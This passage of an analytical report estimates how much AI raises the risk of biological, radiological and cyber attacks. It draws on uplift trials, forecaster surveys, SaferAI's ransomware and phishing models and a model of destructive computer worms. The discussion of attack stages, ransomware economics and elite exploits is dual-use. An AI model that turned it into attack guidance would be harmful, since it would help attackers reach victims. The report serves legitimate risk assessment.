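The trial did give a much better estimate of the baseline. The median virologist surveyed beforehand expected 30% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. Novices were less capable than virologists thought, which implies a lower current risk but leaves more room for AI to increase it, because a success rate of 6.6% can rise up to 15-fold, compared with 3.3-fold for a rate of 30%.

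### Newer trials

Trials with newer models have mostly tested written or computer-based work, where AI tends to have larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review notes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, and that the benefit may depend on the user's expertise.

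Anthropic ran two biology trials as part of its evaluation of Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on that evaluation, participants who used the model to write a virology protocol made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. But if errors followed a Poisson distribution, the chance of making none would rise from 0.14% to 1.4%. A small trial would probably record no successes with either model, despite the tenfold increase. Errors probably cluster among less able participants, however, so the true change could be quite different.

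Amazon researchers tried to measure severity as well as success in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased AI model. Nobody carried out any part of the plans. Experts who didn't know which plans involved AI estimated each plan's chance of delivering a weapon and, except in the nuclear scenario, its chance of causing the intended mass casualties (at least 100).

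For biological plans written or revised with AI, experts' estimates averaged about 7% for the chance of successful delivery and 2.6% for the chance of mass casualties. For radiological plans, the averages were 23% and 21%. If AI raised only the chance that a delivered weapon caused mass casualties, successful deliveries would become more severe but not more frequent. The two estimates can therefore be used to separate frequency from severity, although they depend entirely on expert judgment.

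Gupta and colleagues found "material uplift" only for radiological attacks, and it no longer appeared in retests after the company added safeguards. They counted an increase as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's full range. A rise in the chance of delivery from 2% to 7% would not qualify, because it covers only 5% of the range, even though it would multiply attack frequency by 3.5. They found no material uplift in biology, but there could still have been a large relative uplift on such measures.

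Companies also have to make decisions before this evidence is complete. MCNAIR notes in a review of Anthropic's risk assessment for Mythos 5.1 that the company already treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. This position is much stronger than the 2025 laboratory trial could support, but it concerns a newer model.

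### Completion and speed in cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the research organization RAND to run a trial of cyberattack skills. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 participants three simulated multi-step attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

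Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Most estimates for completing whole attacks were not statistically significant.

A risk model needs the ratio of the two success rates, which can't be calculated from the percentage-point difference alone. An 18-point increase is a 2.8-fold uplift from a baseline of 10%, but only a 1.36-fold uplift from a baseline of 50%. For harder attacks, where almost everyone in both groups fails, the difference is close to zero but the ratio could still have almost any value.

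Aguirre and colleagues measured speed separately. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but neither result was statistically significant. These figures also include only people who finished, and AI may have affected who did. If AI helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have given up, the comparison would understate how much time AI saved each person.

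Even a reliable 2.2-fold speed-up would not necessarily mean 2.2 times as many attempts. If only half the time an attack takes goes on the work that AI speeds up, and the rest goes on choosing victims and waiting, the attacker could make

1/(0.5 + 0.5/2.2) = 1.4 times as many attempts.

Attackers short of money or victims might not make more attempts. Attackers could also spend the time they save making each attempt more likely to succeed, or more harmful.

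A harmless task gives a clearer measure of how much newer models speed up work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both groups used AI, so the speed-up over working without it could be larger. METR described the study as a pilot, and participants faced no defenders who might notice them.

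In the RAND trial, novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Outside a trial, that could raise the number of attackers as well as their success rate, because some people who would otherwise have given up at the start would make a serious attempt. Safeguards worked against this uplift by refusing at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants had to ask three or more further times.

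Phishing shows why success and cost need separate measurements. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. The share of recipients who clicked a link was 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for personalized emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with some human help. With only about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be between 35% and 73%.

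The size of the uplift depends on what the attacker would otherwise have done. AI multiplied the click rate by 4.5 for a criminal who would otherwise send generic emails. It did not change the click rate for one who already writes expert emails, but it cut the work of researching and writing each message. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences. A trial that compared only AI and expert click rates would have found no uplift, even though attackers could now make many more attempts. A click is only one step toward a loss, so neither number measures how often a fraud succeeds.

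### From trial results to the risk of an epidemic

Forecasters have tried to estimate what trials don't measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people.

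| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The fivefold increase in the second row combines an estimate of uplift with forecasters' broader expectations about AI progress. A forecaster who learns that AI has passed a hard test also learns that AI is improving quickly, and may expect other dangerous abilities to follow. The forecast also concerns a single threshold, so it can't show whether forecasters expected more attempts, more successes or deadlier epidemics.

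Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implied a 2028 risk of about 1.5% by then. Yet the median in a later survey by the same institute was again 0.3%, even before participants learned the results of the Active Site trial. The panels were different, but the later definition was slightly broader, since it also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Many forecasters may not have known that AI had passed the test, or may have decided that the test mattered less than the first panel assumed.

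*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that later survey of 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists). The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in the Active Site trial, but 6.6% and 5.2% did. Forecasters thus underestimated AI's performance on a written test but overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. Superforecasters came closest, with median predictions of 8% and 16%.

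Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was small compared with the initial disagreement among forecasters, a quarter of whom had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

Parry and colleagues also asked what forecasters would conclude if a repeat of the trial in 2026 had a different result. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, the median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% of the AI group succeeded, the median risk would be 1.3%.

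### Why a fivefold uplift only doubles the risk

Economists measure this kind of response with an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. For large changes,

elasticity = ln(risk ratio) / ln(success ratio) = ln(0.7/0.3) / ln(5) = 0.53

A model that multiplies attempts by success rate predicts an elasticity of 1, so five times the success rate would mean five times the risk. The forecasts imply a lower elasticity, and rounding can't explain the difference, because even unrounded forecasts of 0.25% and 0.75% would give an elasticity of only 0.68.

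The forecast for a 50% success rate adds important information. Between 25% and 50%, success doubles and risk rises 1.9-fold, an elasticity of 0.89. A curve with a constant elasticity of 0.53 doesn't fit this, but a straight line that starts above zero fits well:

risk = 0.2% + 0.02 × success rate

| Success rate in the hypothetical trial | Median forecast | Proportional model | Constant elasticity of 0.53 | Straight line |
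|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

On the simplest reading of the line, about 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3% risk come from sources unrelated to novices' skills, and the other 0.1 points rise in proportion to novices' success. Allowing for rounding in the first two forecasts, the fixed part could be between half and four-fifths of the original risk.

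Parry and colleagues count accidental releases from laboratories as human-caused outbreaks. These accidents are an obvious candidate for the fixed part, because AI that helps a novice attacker would not necessarily make a professional laboratory less safe. AI might still cause some accidents if it led more inexperienced people to work with dangerous viruses.

Skilled attackers could make up the rest. People who can already do the laboratory work gain little from help with it, which fits the smaller gains among technical participants in the RAND trial. But AI good enough to increase novices' success fivefold might also help skilled people with harder problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts could use it to work in neighboring fields where they lack training. If forecasters expected this, they would also raise their estimate of the risk from skilled attackers,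 and the elasticity would be closer to 1.

Other bottlenecks are an incomplete explanation, because a bottleneck that is the same for everyone lowers the risk without changing the elasticity. An attacker who makes a virus still has to take other steps before it can cause an epidemic. Suppose only one in 50 of those who succeed in the laboratory would complete those steps. The risk would then be 50 times lower at every level of laboratory success, but five times as many laboratory successes would still mean five times as many epidemics.

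Bottlenecks do lower the elasticity if the people AI helps are worse at the remaining steps. Suppose the original 5% keep their chance of getting through those steps, and the additional 20% have a third of that chance. The risk then rises by a factor of

(5 + 20/3) / 5 = 2.33

which is exactly 0.7/0.3. With 50% success the same assumption gives a risk of 1.2%, as the straight line does. Forecasters who considered no accidents and no skilled attackers could therefore have given the same answers.

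So could forecasters who doubted that the trial was relevant. Suppose they thought there was a one-third chance that epidemic risk was proportional to success in the trial, and a two-thirds chance that the two were unrelated. After a fivefold uplift, their average forecast would be

1/3 × 1.5% + 2/3 × 0.3% = 0.7%

This doubt is epistemic uncertainty, unlike a fixed background of accidents. If the background were fixed, the best estimate of the risk after a fivefold uplift would be 0.7%. Under this doubt, 0.7% is a weighted average of two possible risks, 0.3% and 1.5%, and more research could show which is right.

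Three median forecasts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and medians may not describe how any one person reasoned. Asking each forecaster for separate estimates of accidents, attacks by skilled people and attacks by novices would help. If the fixed part is mostly accidents, an analyst modeling deliberate attacks by novices should apply the full fivefold uplift to those attacks and keep the accident estimate unchanged. Using an elasticity of 0.53 for the attacks would understate their increase by more than half. This matters for the lone-attacker model described later, which uses a hypothetical trial result as its trigger.

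Forecasters did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. On the straight line, 11% corresponds to an annual risk of 0.42%. But they made those predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues found that planning errors caused much of the failure in one core task, and that newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that led to those errors.

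## Expert-estimated models of cyberattack

Trials measure only some of AI's effects, and the epidemic forecasts give only a single total. SaferAI's models of cyberattack build a total from separate estimates. Experts, or AI systems playing experts, estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the success rate and the damage, and a computer combines the answers. SaferAI published nine such models in December 2025. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and offer them as illustrations to criticize and improve.

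### Nine scenarios

Each model covers one combination of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs with a budget of up to $1,000 to the top cyber units of leading states.

| Attack | Attacker | Estimated risk with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud against smaller organizations | Individual amateur | Rose most |
| Data theft and extortion | One to three people | Rose |
| Selling access to companies' networks | One to three people | Rose |
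| Overloading a company's online services | Professional criminal group | Rose |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | Professional criminal group | Rose |
| Ransomware, large companies | Professional criminal group | Fell |
| Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Leading cyber institution | Rose |
| Sabotage of a major electricity company | Leading cyber institution | Rose |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | Top state unit | Fell |

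Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. A rise in risk in seven of the nine scenarios is therefore weak evidence that AI increases the risk of most kinds of cyberattack.

All nine models use the same formula:

expected annual loss = actors × attempts per actor × success rate × damage per success

To estimate the success rate, they divide each attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They then multiply the stages' success rates, as in the earlier five-step example.

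### A baseline built from public data

The model of ransomware against smaller companies covers attacks by groups of about ten people who rent ransomware from its developers, steal a company's files, lock the originals and demand payment. The victims have 75 to 250 employees and $10 million to $50 million in revenue.

Murray and colleagues estimate the number of actors by starting with about 700 affiliates, the groups and individuals who rent ransomware. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person groups, that 80 of the 200 attack companies of this size, that 32 of the 80 both steal and lock files, and that about 10 of the 32 get in by the route the scenario covers. Each step is a rough guess, and the final estimate ranges from 1 to 40.

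Three calculations of attempts per group gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the final estimate was 200. The 150 is the number of attempts ten people could manage, and the 400 is the number they would need for a steady income. The 350 comes from dividing known successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%. If the true rate were 5%, the same successes would imply 700 attempts. Criminals rarely publish their failures, so there is better evidence for the number of successes than for the number of attempts or the success rate.

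The figure of 350 attempts a year is also based on the assumption that each person in the group succeeds three or four times a year. Some of the data behind that assumption are for successes per affiliate, but elsewhere in the model an affiliate is a whole group. With 3.5 successes per group instead of per person, the calculation would give 35 attempts a year, below the model's lowest plausible value of 75.

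The attack has nine stages that can fail, with probabilities of success between 50% and 90%. Their product is 6.4%. Damage per success is $815,000, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The result is

10 × 200 × 0.064 = 128 successful attacks a year

128 × $0.815 million = $104 million a year

(Murray and colleagues round the damage to $0.8 million and get $102 million.)

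The model counts only attacks that succeed at every stage, so it leaves out partial success. With these probabilities, another 32 attacks a year steal the files but fail at the last stage, locking the originals. The formula assigns them zero cost, although the victims would still have a serious data breach. If AI helped attackers complete the last stage, the model would show 32 more attacks a year at full cost, even though part of the real change would be greater harm from attacks that were already happening.

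Small errors in the stage probabilities also compound. If all nine probabilities were 10% too high, the overall success rate would be 2.4 times too high. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates. They falsified three of twelve probabilities and warned the reviewer, a cybersecurity expert, that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three, but suggested 60% for a probability they had raised from 50% to 85%. A review like this can catch large errors but probably not errors of 10%. Such errors matter less for uplift than for total loss, because an error that affects the baseline and the AI estimate equally cancels out of their ratio.

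### Benchmark scores as evidence

To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI used two sets of test problems to measure how capable the attackers' AI is. Cybench has about 40 hacking-competition tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It doesn't rank its tasks by difficulty, so the researchers had a language model do so, and an expert checked part of the list.

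For each stage or quantity, experts imagined that attackers had an AI that could reliably solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and estimated the new value. Some of the tests are only weakly related to the values being estimated. For example, the estimated chance that a victim pays depends on the AI's performance on Cybench, whose cryptography tasks show little about negotiation. Several experts said they found it hard to infer one from the other.

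The models compare the baseline with two levels of AI. One represents the best systems of late 2025, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring 55% on most of Cybench and OpenAI's o3 scoring 12.5% on BountyBench. The other is an AI that can solve every task in both sets.

Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, which complicates setting the 2025 level. On BountyBench, o3 found the flaws in five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 by difficulty. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113, then treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including 15 would exceed 113. An AI that solves 14 easy tasks and one that solves five mostly hard ones could help attackers in quite different ways. The BountyBench results also left out newer models, so they thought they had probably underestimated the best AI of the time.

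The baseline may also include some AI help. It is meant to describe attackers whose AI can't solve even the easiest task, but some of its data are from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-4o could already solve 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. Any such help would make the estimated uplift too low.

AI has advanced well beyond its 2025 level. The best models of 2026 nearly complete the 32-step network attack described earlier, which no older model could finish. That is a different test, so it doesn't show exactly where current models fall on SaferAI's scale. But the estimates for 2025 AI are out of date, and those for an AI that solves every task probably fit current models better.

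### Volume, efficacy and target uplift

Volume uplift multiplies attempts and efficacy uplift multiplies the success rate, so the product of the two is the uplift in attack frequency.

We can calculate both from the published estimates for ransomware against smaller companies. The table gives simulated experts' most likely value for each quantity, multiplied together as in the baseline.

| | Baseline | 2025 AI | AI that solves every task |
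|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per actor | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Success rate | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Successful attacks a year | 128 | 282 | 623 |
| Product of the most likely values | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

With 2025 AI, volume uplift is 1.3 and efficacy uplift is 1.7. With an AI that solves every task, both are 2.2. Damage per successful attack rises by only 12% and 16% respectively, so almost all the estimated uplift in this scenario is in attack frequency.

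Multiplying the most likely values is useful for comparing the columns but gives a poor estimate of the total. For 2025 AI, it gives an annual loss of $258 million, while the most likely loss in SaferAI's simulation is $103 million. The simulated figure is lower because the ranges for several stages extend far below their most likely values. Comparing it with the multiplied baseline of $102 million would wrongly suggest that AI made no difference. The simulation's 90% range, from $9 million to $1.7 billion, is far wider than the differences between these estimates.

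All of these figures are for the case where every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI. If only 40% had access and the rest stayed at the baseline, an uplift of 2.5 would shrink to 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.6. Murray and colleagues left out safeguards because attackers could still get around them, but suggested adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. They also held defenses constant, partly because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do.

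Target uplift, the move to larger victims, counts as a change in severity, but it works by changing the mix of attacks. Suppose attackers succeed against 90 small companies at $0.8 million each and 10 large ones at $8 million each, for a total loss of $152 million. If AI led them to succeed against 80 small and 20 large companies instead, the total would be $224 million, or 47% more. The number of successful attacks and the loss per company of each size would stay the same.

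Murray and colleagues looked for target uplift by comparing paired scenarios with small and large victims, but found no clear sign of it for ransomware. The estimated number of groups attacking smaller companies rose with AI, as did their number of successes, while both rose little for large companies. These estimates suggest that AI makes attacks on small victims more frequent, as in the earlier example of cheaper attempts.

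As AI improved, the number of attackers targeting major electricity companies rose relative to the number targeting regional ones, but successful attacks on major companies rose less. If both estimates are right, AI encourages more attackers to target major companies but doesn't help them much to succeed. Counting only attempts would then overstate the increase in severity.

This method also needs a baseline above zero. If no amateurs attack a certain kind of industrial plant today, any multiplier still gives zero, even if some would attack with AI. Murray and colleagues regard directly estimating how many would do so as a separate problem.

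### What the nine models found

2025-level AI raised the estimated success rate in every scenario except data theft and espionage. The estimated number of attempts rose most for email fraud and data theft, and fell for espionage. More skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than amateurs. Total estimated risk was higher with an AI that solves every task than with 2025-level AI.

The largest contributor to uplift varied by scenario. It was the number of actors in some, and the success rate or damage in others. The fourth quantity, attempts per actor, was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought that extra attempts would increase the risk of being caught and would require more infrastructure, which AI does not supply.

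The human experts had raised similar points about ransomware. They agreed that AI could automate much of the technical work, but some doubted that criminals would want the attention that many more attacks would bring. On the number of actors, some argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is being accepted. LockBit, for example, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to use old, freely available ransomware code instead of joining an operation.

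The experts also disagreed about severity. Some pointed out that criminals already set ransoms according to what a company can afford, and that a larger demand might put it out of business. Others imagined crueler attacks, such as threats to harm hospital patients, that could bring in much larger payments. The tail of the damage distribution would stay light if victims' wealth capped ransoms, but a new kind of threat could make it heavier. The model reduces both views to a single average for damage.

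### Dividing the uplift among its causes

Murray and colleagues calculate each quantity's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes. The method adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes.

The order matters if the result is in dollars. Suppose AI doubles attempts, triples the success rate and raises damage per success by half. The running example's expected annual loss of $6 million becomes

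$6 million × 2 × 3 × 1.5 = $54 million.

The extra attempts raise the loss by $6 million if they are added first (from $6 million to $12 million) and by $27 million if they are added last (from $27 million to $54 million).

Murray and colleagues avoid this by using the logarithm of the loss. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each cause adds the same amount in any order:

ln 2 + ln 3 + ln 1.5 = 0.69 + 1.10 + 0.41 = 2.20 = ln 9

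The Shapley value of each cause is then just the logarithm of its multiplier, and its share is that logarithm divided by the total.

| Cause | Multiplier | Logarithm | Share of uplift in expected loss | Share of uplift in $100 million attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2 | 0.69 | 32% | 29% |
| Success rate | 3 | 1.10 | 50% | 46% |
| Damage per success | 1.5 | 0.41 | 18% | 25% |

These shares don't measure how much loss a defender could prevent. Blocking only the increase in the success rate would cut the loss from $54 million to $18 million, removing 75% of the $48 million that AI added. Blocking only the extra attempts would remove 56%, and blocking only the extra damage would remove 38%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because blocking one increase also reduces the effect of the other two.

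The last column applies the same method to the frequency of very large attacks, assuming a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1.5. Raising the harm from every attack by 50% makes large losses 1.5^1.5 = 1.84 times as frequent, so the logarithm for damage is multiplied by the tail exponent and damage's share rises from 18% to 25%. If AI also made the tail heavier, the shares would depend on the size of loss the analyst chose. SaferAI's published shares cover only expected loss, so a quantity with a small share could still matter a lot for catastrophes.

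The shares also don't measure the size of the total uplift. If AI raised three quantities by 1% and the fourth by 10%, the fourth would have a 76% share of a small change. This may help explain why the shares were more extreme for 2025 AI than for an AI that solves every task. When some quantities fall, Murray and colleagues divide by the sum of the absolute values. If the number of actors doubled and damage halved, their shares would be 50% and −50%, even though the expected loss stayed the same.

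In the ransomware table, for an AI that solves every task, success rate and attack volume each account for 46% of the uplift. Volume combines the number of actors (33%) and attempts per actor (13%), and listing these separately makes volume look less important than success rate. The finding that attempts per actor was never the largest contributor is therefore compatible with a large increase in total attempts.

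### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. They then discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters and estimated again. To save effort, the organizers didn't ask about attack stages that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

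The four stages left out by that shortcut have a combined success rate of 59%, so the overall rate can't exceed 59% even if AI makes success certain at the other five. This limits efficacy uplift in this scenario to 9.2-fold. The number of actors, attempts per actor and damage have no such limit.

The experts disagreed most about those three unbounded quantities, and their disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same at every capability level. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of an upper limit might explain both patterns. But the lack of a limit also means that the experts disagreed most about quantities that can raise the expected loss indefinitely, including the one that represents severity.

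Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and estimated one quantity at only a third of it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. Experts should usually have given wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. Some did, but the width of other experts' ranges had almost no connection to how far their guesses were from the average.

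For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates while answering as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where both humans and simulated experts gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70%.

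These differences multiply, so if the simulated experts' figures for actors, attempts per actor and damage were each half the human experts' figures, their total would be an eighth as large. The two groups' estimates of total uplift sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. If the same bias affects the other eight scenarios, their estimated uplift is lower than human experts would have estimated.

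SaferAI had not compared either set of estimates with later attacks, so the human estimates are not necessarily more accurate. The human average was higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so it depended heavily on the largest estimates.

Agreement among the simulated experts is weak evidence, because all five are the same language model with different instructions. They were also less consistent about the effect of better AI, sometimes predicting less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they were told that it could also solve all the easier ones.

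### How a narrower range can lower the estimate

Estimated risk fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. This was partly because the simulated experts thought 2025 AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and partly because of a side effect of how the method turns answers into averages.

The mean of the PERT distribution described earlier depends partly on its highest and lowest values. Suppose the baseline runs from 0 to 80 actors, with 10 most likely. A simulated expert expects AI to raise the most likely number to 12 but gives a much narrower range of 8 to 20.

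baseline mean = (0 + 4 × 10 + 80)/6 = 20 actors

mean with AI = (8 + 4 × 12 + 20)/6 = 12.7 actors

The expert believes AI increases the number of attackers by 20%, but the average falls by 37%. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, even though they had seen it. The researchers link this to negative contributions in several scenarios, including some where the total rose.

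The count of seven rises and two falls is therefore partly a result of the method. Without this effect, the falls might have been smaller or become rises, and some of the rises would probably have been larger. Asking for a multiplier would avoid the problem. If the expert answered "1.2 times the baseline", the whole range would move together and the mean would rise from 20 to 24.

### Recovering a frequency-of-severity curve

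Murray and colleagues' simulations show only uncertainty about the average annual loss. The ransomware model's upper figure of $1.7 billion therefore means there is a 5% chance that the true average is higher, not a 5% chance of losing that much in a particular year.

Their methodology paper gives examples of claims that its method should support. One is 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion, which the method's output can support. Another is a given probability that actual annual damage will exceed some amount, which also requires a model of how losses vary from year to year.

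The distinction matters little when attacks are frequent and similar in size. With an average of 128 successful ransomware attacks a year, the count typically varies by about 9% due to chance, which is much less than the uncertainty about the average. The distinction matters far more for rare attacks. Suppose one successful attack on a major electricity company happens every 50 years and costs $5 billion. The average loss is $100 million a year, about the same as in the ransomware scenario, but 98% of years have no loss.

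Part of a frequency-of-severity curve can be recovered from the simulation. Each draw contains an average damage per success, along with a number of actors, attempts per actor and a success rate, which multiply to give the frequency of successful attacks. Each scenario can therefore supply one step of a staircase curve like the one Kaplan and Garrick described, using its average damage and its frequency. If AI raised the frequency of the most damaging scenarios more than the others, a larger share of successful attacks would fall at the high-damage end of the curve, even if damage stayed the same in every scenario.

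A staircase with all nine scenarios as steps would still be incomplete, because Murray and colleagues narrowed the scenarios to make them easier to estimate, and many attacks fall outside all nine. They also define an attack as having a single target, so no step represents one break-in that spreads to thousands of companies. Some of the scenarios may also overlap. The model of criminals who sell access to networks includes the damage when buyers use that access for ransomware, and some of the same losses could also appear in a ransomware scenario.

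The curve within each scenario can't be recovered, because the model has only an average for damage. In the ransomware scenario, all three of these assumptions give 128 successful attacks a year and an expected annual loss of $104 million:

| Assumption about damage | Attacks over $10 million, a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack costs $815,000 | 0 | Never happens |
| Pareto, tail exponent 2 | 0.21 | 4.7 years |
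| Pareto, tail exponent 1.5 | 0.57 | 21 months |

Running the simulation more times would not help choose between them. Even the two-loop simulation would first need someone to supply a distribution of individual losses.

Experts could estimate that distribution, but it would be hard. One in 600 successful attacks costs more than $10 million if the exponent is 2, compared with one in 220 if it is 1.5. Few people could tell those rates apart from experience. Insurance records could provide better evidence if they contained enough comparable cases. Among 10,000 ransomware losses at companies of this size, about 17 would exceed $10 million with an exponent of 2, and about 45 with an exponent of 1.5.

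## A model of destructive computer worms

SaferAI's models of cyberattack count one victim per attack, so they leave out worms, which copy themselves from computer to computer without further work by the attacker. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written at the AI governance research organization GovAI, estimates how much AI could add to the damage from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. Its model assumes that AI can make such worms more frequent but can't make each one more harmful. Halstead and Righetti also surveyed experts and forecasters, and some of the answers can be used to test that assumption.

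### The assumed uplift

Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Better security later made this too difficult for most of them. Since 2009, only two data-damaging worms have cost $1 billion or more: North Korea's WannaCry and Russia's NotPetya. Both appeared in 2017, soon after a group leaked powerful hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Halstead and Righetti conclude that making such tools, which they call "elite exploits", is the main technical bottleneck. They define an elite exploit as one that works on more than 10 million systems and doesn't depend on a mistake by the victim.

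The worm model represents uplift as a hypothetical study result in which a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone with access to the best AI, can make an elite exploit in three months of full-time effort. By default, it assumes that anyone can download the AI and that the AI has no safeguards.

The survey had 21 respondents in its first wave, in July and August 2025, and 17 in its second, in December 2025 and January 2026. Thirteen in each wave were superforecasters, and the rest were cybersecurity experts, eight in the first wave and four in the second. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts of the report.

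### Capability, willingness and damage

The model divides attackers into five classes. Capability is the chance that a member of a class could create a data-damaging worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one member would release one if able. Multiplying them gives p, the chance that the class releases a worm that year, and the classes combine as follows:

chance of at least one worm = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₅)

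expected damage = chance of at least one worm × damage per worm

The table shows Halstead and Righetti's own median estimates without further AI progress. The last column multiplies the three before it.

| Attackers | Able to make the tool | Able to do the rest | At least one willing | Chance of a worm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
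| Teams of ten | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| The most capable states | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

The strongest states are able to launch destructive worms but are mostly unwilling to do so. Individuals are willing but lack the ability, so AI that helps them would give it to the people most likely to use it.

Together these estimates give a 4.2% chance of a worm each year. The median expert's answers give about 38%, and the median superforecaster's about 26%. Much of the gap comes from the estimates of willingness, which Halstead and Righetti put at 4% for teams of ten, compared with 60% for the median expert and 90% for the median superforecaster.

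The assumed uplift raises the chance of a worm's release surprisingly little if AI helps only with the bottleneck. Raising lone professionals' ability to make the tool from 0.1% to 25% gives them a 1.7% chance of releasing a worm (25% × 8% × 85%). The total chance rises from 4.2% to 5.8%, or 1.4-fold. If AI also made the remaining work certain to succeed, the total would be 25%, a nearly sixfold rise. Halstead and Righetti think AI that can make such tools would probably be good at the other tasks too, but acknowledge that the expected damage depends heavily on whether this is true.

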